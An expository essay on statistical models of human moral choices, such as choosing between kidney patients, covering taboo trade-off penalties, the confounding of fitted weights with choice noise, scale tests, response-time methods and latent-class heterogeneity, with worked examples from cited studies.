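Someone who counts the features in each patient's favour picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two features to one. A model cannot reproduce this cycle if it always makes the patient with the higher score the more likely choice, whether or not it edits the features first. The simulated decider who only counted features was also the only one of the five cases in which the two-stage model did not come out ahead.

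Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding and that people often depart from it. They ask whether a model built on such axioms matches the process people use or an idealised version of it.

### What people report doing

The simulated rules came from the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, in which 20 people in the United States each talked through three pairs of patients. Half described thresholds or other uses of a feature that a fixed weight cannot represent. One saw no reason to distinguish between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering either way.

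Another participant came close to the strict-order rule, putting years of life first and considering dependents only if the years were similar. Treating similar years as tied can also produce circular choices. Suppose this person ignores any difference of less than five years. Patient X gains 10 years and has two dependents, Y gains 13 and has one, and Z gains 16 and has none. The participant would choose X over Y and Y over Z because of dependents, but Z over X because of years of life.

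Some people used points. One gave the first patient three points and the second two, then mentioned that dependents and years of life counted for more. Others narrowed a difficult choice down to one feature, though not always the same one. Given the same hard pair, one participant went by years of life, while another decided that the pros and cons cancelled out, went by time on the waiting list, and chose the other patient.

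These reports count against a single formula for everybody, but they do not clearly refute weighing. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said assigning weights and adding them up came closest to what they did. They could say which features weighed more but could not give precise weights. Some also confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend.

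People may also leave out considerations they did not notice were influencing them, and three pairs are too few to check whether a reported rule predicts someone's choices. Cousins and colleagues had hundreds of choices per person but no interviews. With both, researchers could, for example, write down the rule a participant describes and test whether it predicts that participant's next hundred choices better than fitted weights do. They would have to repeat the test over time, because a person's best-fitting model can change from one session to the next.

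### When people object to the trade

Some people will compare any two features but dislike certain exchanges, such as accepting deaths in return for money. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) added a penalty for such exchanges to the logit model:

$$V = \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \tau \, I .$$

Here the *β*s are ordinary weights, and *I* is 1 if an option makes something "sacred" worse, such as safety, to improve something ordinary, such as taxes, and 0 otherwise. A negative *τ* means that people dislike making the trade itself, beyond what they lose by it.

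The researchers asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered the annual car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Chorus (2019) reports in *Discrete choice analysis & taboos* that the penalty improved the log-likelihood from −598 to −589. The average error in predicted support for a policy fell from 3.3 percentage points to 3.0. For policies with a taboo trade, it fell from 3.7 to 2.7.

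These gains are modest, but including the penalty changes what the weights appear to mean. Without it, the weights on deaths and on injuries were both 19 per cent larger. The ordinary model had no separate term for people's reluctance to make the trade, so that reluctance appeared as extra concern for safety.

The penalty can be interpreted in more than one way. In the main version of the model, people's penalties vary around an average. Chorus also tried a version with two groups, one with no penalty and one with a penalty so large that its members practically never accept a taboo trade. The fitted share of the second group was 23 per cent, but only 16 of the 99 commuters (about 16 per cent) opposed every policy with a taboo trade, and some of them may have had other reasons.

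Interpretations can differ by much more than 19 per cent. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025), 708 Dutch people chose between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die for lack of coverage. Under the ordinary model, respondents would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. Under a model with taboo penalties, they would pay only €0.57 a month for this, but a further €20.26 to avoid a policy that cut premiums at the cost of lives, however many lives were at stake.

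Both models explained little of the variation in answers. After adjusting for the number of parameters, the ordinary model's log-likelihood was 3.2 per cent better than random guessing, and the taboo model's was 4.3 per cent better. In a second experiment, about organ transplants, the average penalty was close to zero. A penalty appeared in only one of the four fitted groups, which contained about 16 per cent of respondents, and the evidence for it there was weak.

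Smeele and colleagues did not test which model predicts new choices better. They also set the penalty for taboo trades to zero in any group where it came out as a clear bonus, because a liking for such trades would contradict the theory. The final models therefore could not show the opposite of what the researchers expected.

A penalty also doesn't capture someone who refuses a trade outright, such as the strict-order person. No premium balances a life for that person, so a figure in euros per life has no meaning. According to research that Smeele and colleagues cite, utility models are especially poor at imitating rules like the strict order when options that are better in one respect tend to be worse in another. A survey that draws each feature independently contains fewer such conflicts than one designed around them.

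Researchers rarely make these comparisons. In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies, 55 of them on choice models. Within that group, every health study of hypothetical choices used a standard utility function with fitted weights, and only one tried a different decision rule, the taboo penalty. Researchers have therefore never tested most published health models of this kind against another account of how people decide.

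### When the process does not matter

Someone who only wants to predict choices may see no point in asking how people make them. Cousins and colleagues accept this for some uses, such as online recommendations. Someone who cares only about accuracy might even use a neural network instead of a readable model.

The argument holds when the model will face the same kinds of options as the survey and is needed only to predict choices. For example, participants in Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking survey judged every possible pair of profiles. If a kidney exchange describes patients only by the survey's three attributes and uses the model only to choose between two of them, two models that predict the same choices will send every kidney to the same patient, so being wrong about how participants decided would do no harm.

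The argument fails when the options change. If a hospital fitted the weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 to choices between patients who had waited up to two years, it would mispredict the strict-order person's choices between patients who had waited up to ten years. This failure matters even more if software searches for the highest-scoring option, because the search may lead to extreme cases where the models disagree.

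The difference between the models also matters when someone uses their weights for another purpose. An insurer that wants to know how much the public would pay to save lives cannot treat €1.98 and €0.57 as interchangeable, even if both models predict equally well. It needs evidence about why people turned down the cheaper policy.

Explanation is another such purpose. A committee that refuses someone a kidney may have to give a reason. If its members follow a strict order, it would be false to say that the other patient's children outweighed the years of waiting, because they never considered the waiting time. Cousins and colleagues argue that readable rules matter most in decisions like these, where there is no correct answer to check predictions against, so people have to judge the reasoning itself. They have not yet shown participants the fitted rules and asked whether the participants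 recognise them.

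## Why fitted weights mix values with noise

Even if people decide by adding up weighted features, a fitted weight doesn't measure how much a feature matters to them, because the weight also depends on how noisy their choices are.

Adding a constant to every utility changes no choice probability, and neither does doubling all the utilities and random terms, because the patient with the higher total stays ahead. So if one person's utilities and random terms are all twice as large as another's, the two will pick each patient with the same probabilities. To see what this does to the weights, write *β*<sub>k</sub> for how much feature *k* matters to someone, *x*<sub>k</sub> for A's value on that feature minus B's, and *s* for the size of the noise. The logit model becomes

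$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots)/s}} .$$

Every *β* in the formula is divided by *s*, so choices can determine only the ratio *β*/*s*, not *β* and *s* separately, however many answers people give. Fitting software sets *s* to 1, so each weight it reports is taste (*β*) divided by noise (*s*).

### Comparing two groups

Imagine that researchers fit the model separately to doctors and nurses and get these results:

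| | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a decade of life gained | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on a child dependent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose the patient who gains one more decade | 88% | 73% |
| Choose the patient with one more dependent | 73% | 62% |
| Choose one more decade over two more dependents | 50% | 50% |

The doctors may care twice as much as the nurses about both features, or the two groups may care equally and the nurses may answer with twice as much noise, perhaps because they did the survey at the end of a shift. Both explanations imply exactly the percentages in the table. Choice modellers say the doctors have the larger scale, meaning that all their weights are larger relative to the noise. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers think much of the apparent difference between individual people's weights is also a difference in scale.

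Ratios of weights avoid this problem because the noise cancels:

$$\frac{\beta_1 / s}{\beta_2 / s} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} .$$

The doctors and nurses both treat an extra decade of life as worth two dependents. A group of surgeons with weights of 1 and 1 would treat it as worth only one, so their tastes would differ from those of the doctors and nurses however noisy each group's choices were. The €1.98 a month that Dutch respondents would pay to save 1,000 lives is also a ratio, the weight on deaths divided by the weight on premiums, so we can compare it with the same figure from another country.

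When the weight in a ratio's denominator is close to zero, a small error in that weight changes the ratio greatly. Ratios also don't measure how much a group cares about any of the features, only how it trades them against each other.

### When the model leaves something out

Noise in this sense includes everything that affects a choice but isn't in the model. Suppose a survey shows how much each patient drinks, and participants take it into account, but the modeller leaves it out. Let *x* be the difference in years of life gained and *β* its weight, let *z* be the effect of the difference in drinking, and let *η* be the remaining noise. Participants pick A when

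$$\beta x + z + \eta > 0 .$$

Assume that *z* and *η* are normally distributed with variances *τ*² and *σ*², and that drinking is unrelated to the other features and to the noise. Then *z* + *η* is also normal, with variance *σ*² + *τ*². In a probit model, which uses normal noise, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With drinking in the model, the fitted weight would have been *β*/*σ*. Without it, the weight shrinks by a factor of

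$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2/\sigma^2}} .$$

If drinking contributes as much variance as the noise, the factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, leaving out a feature that is unrelated to the others doesn't change their weights on average.

The model still predicts correctly with the smaller weight. If *β* and *σ* are both 1, a participant who knows that the patients drink equally picks the one with a one-unit advantage in life gained 84 per cent of the time. The average over all differences in drinking is 76 per cent, which is what the smaller weight predicts. But the smaller weight doesn't show that life gained matters less to these participants than to people in another study whose model included drinking. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratios are still correct. This fails if the missing feature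 is correlated with the others, because its effect then becomes part of their weights, as in Hoffman's example of the clinician.

Researchers can check for a missing feature by showing participants the same pair twice. If the 76 per cent in this example came from pure noise, people would give the same answer both times in 64 per cent of cases. They do so in 75 per cent, because the difference in drinking is the same both times.

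### Testing whether two groups share the same tastes

With only two features, we can compare the groups' ratios by eye. With more features and sampling error, researchers need a formal test of whether one group's weights are a multiple of the other's. The usual one is the Swait–Louviere test, which the choice modellers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published in 1993. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each group and add up the two log-likelihoods.
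2. Fit a joint model in which both groups have the same weights, except that the second group's are all multiplied by a number *λ*. Try different values of *λ* and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood.
3. Double the drop in log-likelihood from step 1 to step 2. If the drop is too large to be chance, conclude that the groups have different tastes, and stop.
4. Otherwise fit the joint model again with *λ* fixed at 1. If the log-likelihood drops a lot further, conclude that the groups share the same tastes but differ in scale.

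With four features, the separate models have eight free parameters and the joint model has five, so the statistic in step 3 has three degrees of freedom. It would exceed 7.81 by chance alone only one time in twenty.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, ran the test on simulated data with known weights. Two groups each made 5,000 choices between three options. Group A's weights on the four features were 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Group B's were 0, 0, 1 and −1, so B ignored the first two features. B's choices were also noisier. The separate models had a combined log-likelihood of −10,929.05, and the joint model fit almost as well, with a test statistic of 0.02. Fixing *λ* at 1 lowered the log-likelihood to −10,941.14, which gives a statistic of about 24. The test therefore supported the wrong conclusion, that A and B had the same tastes and B was just less consistent, with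 a *λ* of 0.32.

The test failed because B's choices were too noisy to reveal the difference. If B had shared A's tastes, its fitted weight on the first feature would have been about 0.04, and 5,000 choices were too few to distinguish that from zero. The joint model then made the mistake hard to notice. It sets B's weights to A's multiplied by a positive number, so B cannot have a weight of zero on a feature where A's weight is nonzero. Researchers who report only A's weights, all four statistically significant, would attribute to B two concerns it doesn't have.

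Even people who answer at random can pass the test. In a real survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, Davis and colleagues separated out 68 who seemed to have chosen at random. Step 3 did not reject the hypothesis that these 68 shared the tastes of the other 250, though it came close (*p* = 0.08). The fitted *λ* was about 0.00000002. Multiplying any set of weights by a number that small makes them all nearly zero, and the random answers were consistent with weights of zero.

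Whether a weight is statistically significant can also depend on which group has its scale set to 1. In a third case, 52 fishers in Chile picked the most and least important reasons for not guarding their fishing grounds against poachers. The fitted model classed a quarter of them as consistent and three-quarters as erratic. In one version of the results, the highest weight was 1.296 and highly significant. Rescaled to the erratic majority's "most important" choices, the same weight was 0.022 and not significant, although the model and its log-likelihood were identical. Davis and colleagues traced such changes to uncertainty about the scale factor. Rescaling by an exactly known factor would shrink a weight and its margin of error by the same proportion, so the weight would remain significant, but uncertainty about the factor makes the rescaled weight less precise.

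None of the 15 published studies they reviewed had rescaled the weights for the less consistent group. When they rescaled the weights in three of the studies, the conclusions hardly changed, because those studies had estimated the scale factor precisely. They recommend that researchers always report the scale factors and a rescaled set of weights for every group. The journal version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, gives examples of papers that made this mistake.

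*Taste or Scale?* (*Medical Decision Making*, 2026) recommends the test for health surveys, few of which check for differences in scale. The author simulated 500 patients and 500 caregivers choosing between cancer treatments. The test statistic was 7.87 for a difference in taste, which was not significant, and 134 for a difference in scale. It is unclear whether this result was correct, because the author writes in one place that both groups had the same weights and in another that each group had its own.

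The author also compared the groups' willingness to pay, which is a ratio of weights and so doesn't depend on scale. Caregivers would have paid about 8,000 Canadian dollars more than patients for each extra month of life (*p* = 0.054). The author calls the gaps between groups negligible, but 8,000 dollars is large compared with the treatments' costs of 5,000 to 20,000 dollars. A better reading is that the results are inconclusive about whether the groups differed.

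Even with unlimited data, the last step of the test depends on an assumption. A *λ* of 0.5 fits equally well whether a group has twice the noise or cares half as much about everything. To measure a difference in noise, researchers have to assume that the groups care equally about something. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland and Sweden, assumes that people in both countries care equally about the purpose of the research. The researchers chose this feature because its weights hadn't differed significantly between the countries in a model without a scale difference. Those weights were taste divided by noise. If they are about equal and we assume that the tastes are equal, the noise has to come out about equal too, so the choice of feature largely decided the result in advance.

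### The shape of the noise

Modellers also have to assume a shape for the noise. Suppose people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. In the logit model, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair and multiply to 9 to 1, so people should choose A over C 90 per cent of the time. In the probit model, a 75 per cent choice rate means a utility gap of 0.674 standard deviations. Two such gaps add up to 1.349, which predicts a rate of 91 per cent.

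These predictions would be hard to distinguish in a survey. Even if researchers knew both 75 per cent figures exactly, they would need about 2,800 answers to the A–C pair before the gap was twice the sampling error. The models differ more in extreme cases. If A beats B and B beats C, each 95 per cent of the time, C should beat A once in 362 choices under the logit model but about once in 2,000 under the probit.

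Choice data can rule out some noise shapes. If the noise in the difference between two options were equally likely to take any value within fixed limits, the two 75 per cent figures would imply that A always beats C, so a single choice of C over A would rule out that shape. But these calculations require the noise to be symmetric and to have the same shape in every pair. Without those assumptions, we can't even tell from choices which option has the higher average utility. Suppose someone's feelings about patients A and B fluctuate, so that B is ahead by 1 point 60 per cent of the time and A is ahead by 2 points the rest of the time. The person usually chooses B, but A is ahead by 0.2 points on average.

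A random utility model defines an option's utility as the average around which its momentary value fluctuates, so the patient someone picks more often is not necessarily the one they prefer. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, give an example in which lopsided noise arises naturally. A person whose tolerance for risk varies between occasions chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. They take the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, but the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher because on some occasions its utility is much greater than the sure payment's.

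The example also depends on an arbitrary unit. Its utilities are measured so that a payment of 1 is always worth 1. We could instead set a payment of 20 to always be worth 1 without changing any choices. The sure payment would then have the higher average utility, also by about 0.05. To say which option is better on average, we need a way to compare differences in utility across occasions, and choices don't provide one.

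This can affect a study's conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman's study of gambles. When Buschena and Zilberman assumed that the noise was equally large in every choice, their data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, but none of the alternatives improved on the standard theory when they fitted the same data and let the noise vary between choices.

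### What response times add

Response times can provide the missing measure. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues start from the well-established psychological finding that people decide faster when two options differ more. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Moral Machine.

Let *p* be the probability that someone chooses A over B. Let *F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) be the share of their A choices that they make within time *t*, and *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) the same share for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

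$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t .$$

If we multiply both sides by 1 − *p*, the condition simplifies to A being chosen at least as often as B within any given response time. Suppose someone answers the same question 100 times, choosing A 60 times and B 40 times. If A leads by 15 to 8 among answers given within two seconds, by 35 to 22 within four seconds, and at every other cutoff, we can conclude that A has the higher average utility. If B had led by 20 to 5 within two seconds, we could not conclude this from the same final count, because the quick choices of B might reflect a few cases in which its utility was much higher than A's.

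The proof uses the link between speed and the size of the lead. Let *D* be A's momentary utility minus B's. If larger differences always produce faster answers, the choices made within a given time are exactly those in which the difference exceeded some size *d*. The condition therefore means that A leads by at least *d* at least as often as B does, for every *d*. The average of *D* is

$$E[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[\,P(D \ge d) - P(D \le -d)\,\big]\, dd ,$$

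and if the expression in brackets is never negative, neither is the average. The argument doesn't assume any particular shape for the noise, or any exact formula linking differences to times. Analysts who believe in the logit or probit model lose nothing by using this test, because data from any model with symmetric noise will pass it in favour of the better option. The same is true of standard drift-diffusion models.

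The result requires that the size of the difference affects speed in the same way whichever option the person picks. Random distractions that slow both answers equally do little harm. Impulses are a more serious problem, because people who feel an immediate urge to save a child may choose the child quickly even when the difference in utility is small. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that such impulses complicate the relationship between speed and preference.

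The method also needs many timed answers to the same question. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) extended it to people who may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, using two existing experiments in which participants had faced the same gambles repeatedly. Repeating questions about kidney patients would be harder, because someone who sees the same two patients fifty times will probably remember how they answered before. Researchers could instead use one answer each from many people to find which patient has the higher average utility in the group, but then a fast reader's quick answer would look like a strong preference.

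Passing the test shows only which option is better on average, not by how much. Under the stronger assumptions that the noise is symmetric and has the same shape in every pair, response times can also predict choices that nobody has made yet. For example, we might have answers for A against C and for B against C, but none for A against B. We first find the time by which B's wins over C make up half of all the answers to that pair, say three seconds. Because the noise is symmetric, B's lead over C is above its average half the time, so an answer at three seconds corresponds to a lead of exactly average size. The predicted probability that A beats B is then the share of all A-against-C answers in which A won within three seconds.

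Researchers can use this to check the shape of the noise. If A beats C 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, the logit model predicts that A beats B 75 per cent of the time, and the probit model predicts 73 per cent. Response times give a third prediction that doesn't rely on either model, though researchers would again need thousands of answers to tell 75 per cent from 73.

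Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use response times to compare the preferences of groups in surveys and to detect when a standard analysis may be inadequate. They also estimate response biases so that researchers can correct for them. For the doctors and nurses, response times could help show whether the nurses really care less, but only if a difference of a given size takes both groups equally long to judge. That might not hold if the nurses are tired at the end of a shift, since they might then be slower as well as less consistent.

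## Why differences between people can distort the fitted utility

The comparison of doctors and nurses used a single set of weights for each group, as if all its members agreed. People in real groups differ in their weights, in how noisy their choices are, or both. Choice modellers call these differences heterogeneity. A pooled model ignores them and fits one set of weights to everyone's choices, so the fitted weights may not match those of any one person.

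### When the average describes nobody

Suppose 30 per cent of people favour patient A by 4 units of utility, and the other 70 per cent favour patient B by 1 unit. A's average lead is

$$0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5 .$$

Under the logit model, people in the smaller group choose A 98.2 per cent of the time, and people in the larger group do so 26.9 per cent of the time. A's share of all choices is therefore

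$$0.3 \times 0.982 + 0.7 \times 0.269 \approx 0.483 .$$

A pooled logit model can match this share exactly only by giving B a utility 0.07 units higher than A's, even though A has the higher average utility. It also implies that people are almost indifferent between the two, though no one in this population is.

The reversal happens because making a strong preference stronger barely changes choices. Someone who favours A by 4 units already picks A almost every time. If the smaller group favoured A by 40 units instead, A's average lead would rise from 0.5 to 11.3, but its share of choices would rise only from 48.3 to 48.8 per cent.

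Averaging people's fitted utilities makes sense only if a unit means the same for everyone, so whether the pooled model has made a mistake depends on that assumption. Choices cannot establish it, because a fitted utility is the strength of a person's preference divided by the noise in their choices. The 30 per cent may favour A by just 1 unit and choose with a quarter of the noise. Every choice probability would stay the same, but the average utility would favour B by 0.4, and the pooled ranking would be right.

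Averages also hide real differences between people. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students choose between ways of dividing money with another person. According to the pooled model, a student who was ahead would give up 33 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar. In a model with three types, about 40 per cent of students would give up 86 cents, and about half would give up 15 cents. The remaining tenth would give up no significant amount when ahead, and when behind they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from the other person. The pooled model can explain that last behaviour only as random error.

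With three or more options, a pooled fit can favour a compromise that nobody much wants. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first group gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average utility (1.33) than medium ones (1), but readers choose medium summaries in 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either alternative, so the pooled model ranks them first.

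The pooled ranking can also depend on which pairs the researchers show. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. Changing the mix of comparisons can change this ranking when groups disagree, but not when everyone has the same utilities. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and calculated the Borda counts for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

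### What repeated answers add

If each person answers only once, the 30/70 population looks exactly like one in which everyone has a 48.3 per cent chance of choosing A. Asking each person the same question again would distinguish the two populations, unless people repeat their first answer from memory. In the 30/70 population, 71 per cent of people would give the same answer twice, compared with 50 per cent if everyone had the same chance of choosing A.

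Shirali and colleagues prove that when people differ, researchers cannot determine from anonymous choices which option has the highest average utility, however many choices they collect. Even knowing just which two answers came from the same person helps, because researchers can then estimate how much people differ.

But two answers per person are not enough to determine the average utility. Suppose that in another population, half the people favour A by 1.45 units and half favour B by 1.69. This population would produce the same proportions as the 30/70 population for single answers and for pairs of answers, although its average utility favours B by 0.12. A third answer from each person would distinguish the two, because 29.8 per cent of people would choose A all three times in the 30/70 population and 26.7 per cent would in the other. A more complex example could match three answers as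 well.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many answers are enough. The number needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of 1/*Δ*, where *Δ* is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Each halving of the gap therefore adds roughly the same number of answers per person, though their better methods also need about four times as many people. The proof assumes that utilities lie within fixed limits and that everyone's answers have the same, known amount of noise. The second assumption rules out the possibility that the 30 per cent simply answer more consistently.

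### Modelling the differences

Most surveys ask each person about many different pairs instead of repeating one. To use such answers, modellers have to assume something about how weights vary. A mixed logit model treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution. The probability of all *T* answers given by person *n* is

$$P_n = \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} L_{nt}(\beta)\right] f(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

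Here *L*<sub>nt</sub>(*β*) is the logit probability of the person's answer to question *t* if their weights are *β*, and *f* describes how common each set of weights is. For each possible set of weights, the model multiplies the probabilities of the person's answers, then averages these products over the population. It multiplies first because a person keeps the same weights across questions. Repeated choices help because someone who favours parents in ten different pairs probably has a large weight on dependents, whereas ten such choices by ten strangers could have many explanations.

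Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model of the Moral Machine answers has this form, with a normal distribution for *f*. The modeller chooses that shape, and the choice affects the model's conclusions. For example, if the weight on a decade of life gained is normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model implies that 16 per cent of people count extra years against a patient, even if nobody does.

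A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few types of people:

$$P_n = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} L_{nt}(\beta_c) ,$$

where *π*<sub>c</sub> is the share of people in class *c* and *β*<sub>c</sub> is that class's weights. The classes are "latent" because nobody observes who belongs to which. The software estimates the weights and shares together, and Bayes' rule then gives each person's probability of belonging to each class. In the 30/70 population, someone who picks A once has a 61 per cent chance of belonging to the smaller group. The chance is 85 per cent after two such answers and 95 per cent after three.

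*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) cites a proof that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model and any distribution of preferences as closely as we like. A close fit is therefore informative only to the extent that the modeller has restricted the distribution.

### Why a better fit does not separate taste from noise

Some modellers try to measure how much of the variation in people's weights is due to variation in noise. They give each person random tastes *β* and a random scale *α*, which multiplies all of that person's weights. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that modellers cannot separate *α* from *β* using choices alone, and can estimate at most how the product *θ* = *αβ* varies between people.

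Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *θ* = log *α* + log *β*. Suppose the logarithms of people's weights on life gained and dependents each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6. If log *α* is independent of the tastes and also varies normally, all of these explanations fit equally well:

- Everyone has the same scale, and people who care more about life gained also tend to care more about dependents (covariance 0.6).
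- Log scale has a variance of 0.6, and the two tastes are unrelated.
- Log scale has a variance of 0.7, and people who care more about life gained tend to care *less* about dependents (covariance −0.1).

A modeller can get a single answer by assuming that tastes are unrelated, but the answer then comes from that assumption.

Hess and Rose illustrate the problem using 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table shows log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

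| How the weights vary | Without random scale | With random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −11,379 | −10,257 |
| Normal, independent | −9,664 | −9,367 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

In the two normal models, adding a random scale improves the log-likelihood by about 300. This large improvement may come from the shape of the taste distribution rather than from differences in noise between people, because multiplying a normally distributed taste by a lognormal scale gives a distribution with longer tails and more skew.

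The last row avoids this problem. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normal, and the product of two lognormals is also lognormal. Adding a random scale to the correlated lognormal model therefore doesn't allow any new distribution shapes, and the improvement almost disappears. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error. People may still differ in noise, but we can't tell how much from these data.

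The choice of model can also change the ratios of weights, which noise leaves unaffected only if the model describes people's tastes correctly. With no variation between people in the Danish model, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 37.91 kroner. When the researchers added a random scale but kept relative tastes the same for everyone, the estimate fell to 8.65 kroner, even though the model fit much better.

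Hess and Train use a choice between energy-efficient appliances to show why correlations between weights are hard to interpret. Some appliances come with a rebate and others with attractive financing. The weights on the two incentives may be positively correlated because people who respond to one also respond to the other, or negatively correlated because people who dislike borrowing prefer rebates. Differences in how noisily people choose also create a positive correlation, because they make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, we cannot tell from the choices how much each cause contributed.

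A popular scale model, the generalized multinomial logit, usually has only one parameter for correlation, although even four features have six correlations between them. That parameter absorbs whatever correlation it can, so a significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in noise. Hess and Train collect published statements and reviewers' comments that claim otherwise. Hess and Rose recommend studying noise by explaining it with something measured separately, such as how engaged people were with the survey.

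Modellers draw similar conclusions from models that express each weight as an amount of money multiplied by the weight on cost. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that rewriting an ordinary logit or latent class model this way does not change its fit. In other mixed logit models, the fit changes only when rewriting implies a different distribution of weights.

Differences in noise can also be mistaken for differences in taste. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) reports simulations in which people's noise was skewed in different directions. When there were seven or more options, a standard test could wrongly indicate that their tastes differed. This error should not affect choices between two patients, because noise skewed in either direction then produces the same logistic formula.

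### Classes as moral views

Latent classes are tempting to interpret because each one looks like a kind of person. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) treat each class's weights as a moral theory in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. They reanalysed the answers of the 99 Dutch car commuters who had judged 16 transport policies in the study of taboo trade-offs, and found three classes. The table gives each class's weight on an increase in the listed feature.

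| | "Financially-driven" (14%) | "Want-it-all's" (65%) | "Efficient" (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |

Martinho and colleagues propose that an AI system could represent society's moral uncertainty by averaging the classes' utilities, weighted by class size. They compared this rule with a pooled model on 5,000 random pairs of policies. The two gave different results for 85 pairs, or 1.7 per cent.

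The average depends on the assumption that utilities are comparable between classes. The "financially-driven" class contains 14 per cent of people but contributes about 30 per cent of the averaged weight on tax. Its members may care unusually strongly about tax, or they may just answer consistently, in which case the rule gives them extra influence for that.

The labels are also questionable. Martinho and colleagues write that members of the first class care only about lowering tax, because no other weight was statistically significant. But the class contains only about 14 people, and its estimated weight on deaths is larger than that of the "efficient" class. Respondents would have paid the tax and spent the travel time themselves, so a large weight on either may reflect self-interest. Some respondents may have looked only at the tax to finish the survey faster.

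Researchers in other studies interpret classes similarly. *Understanding moral trade-offs in pandemic response* sorts 1,045 Dutch respondents into four classes that differ in "moral and economic reasoning". Two of these classes are averse to taboo trade-offs. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds four classes of preferences about the ethics of AI systems, and the researchers assigned the labels.

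That study chose four classes because they had the lowest Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L ,$$

where *k* is the number of parameters, *N* the number of choices and *L* the likelihood. Each extra class improves the fit but adds parameters, and the BIC penalises them. A low value supports the claim that, among the models compared, this number of classes gives the best balance between fit and simplicity. It doesn't show that the population contains that many kinds of people, because a few classes can also approximate a smooth spread of weights.

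The number of classes chosen also depends on the size of the survey. For the Dutch commuters, the BIC was 1,479 with one class, 1,400 with two, 1,370 with three and 1,361 with four. The BIC was still falling at four classes, but Martinho and colleagues kept three because they thought a larger number would be too many to interpret meaningfully. If half as many people had given answers in the same proportions, the BIC would have been lowest with two classes. A much larger survey would probably have supported more than four. So if each class were a moral view, the number of moral views would depend on how many people the researchers surveyed.

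### Evidence that classes are real

Bruhin and colleagues compared fits, but they chose the three-type model because it assigned people to types most clearly and because both the assignments and the types' preferences were stable over time. With two or four types, the assignments were less clear and the preferences changed considerably.

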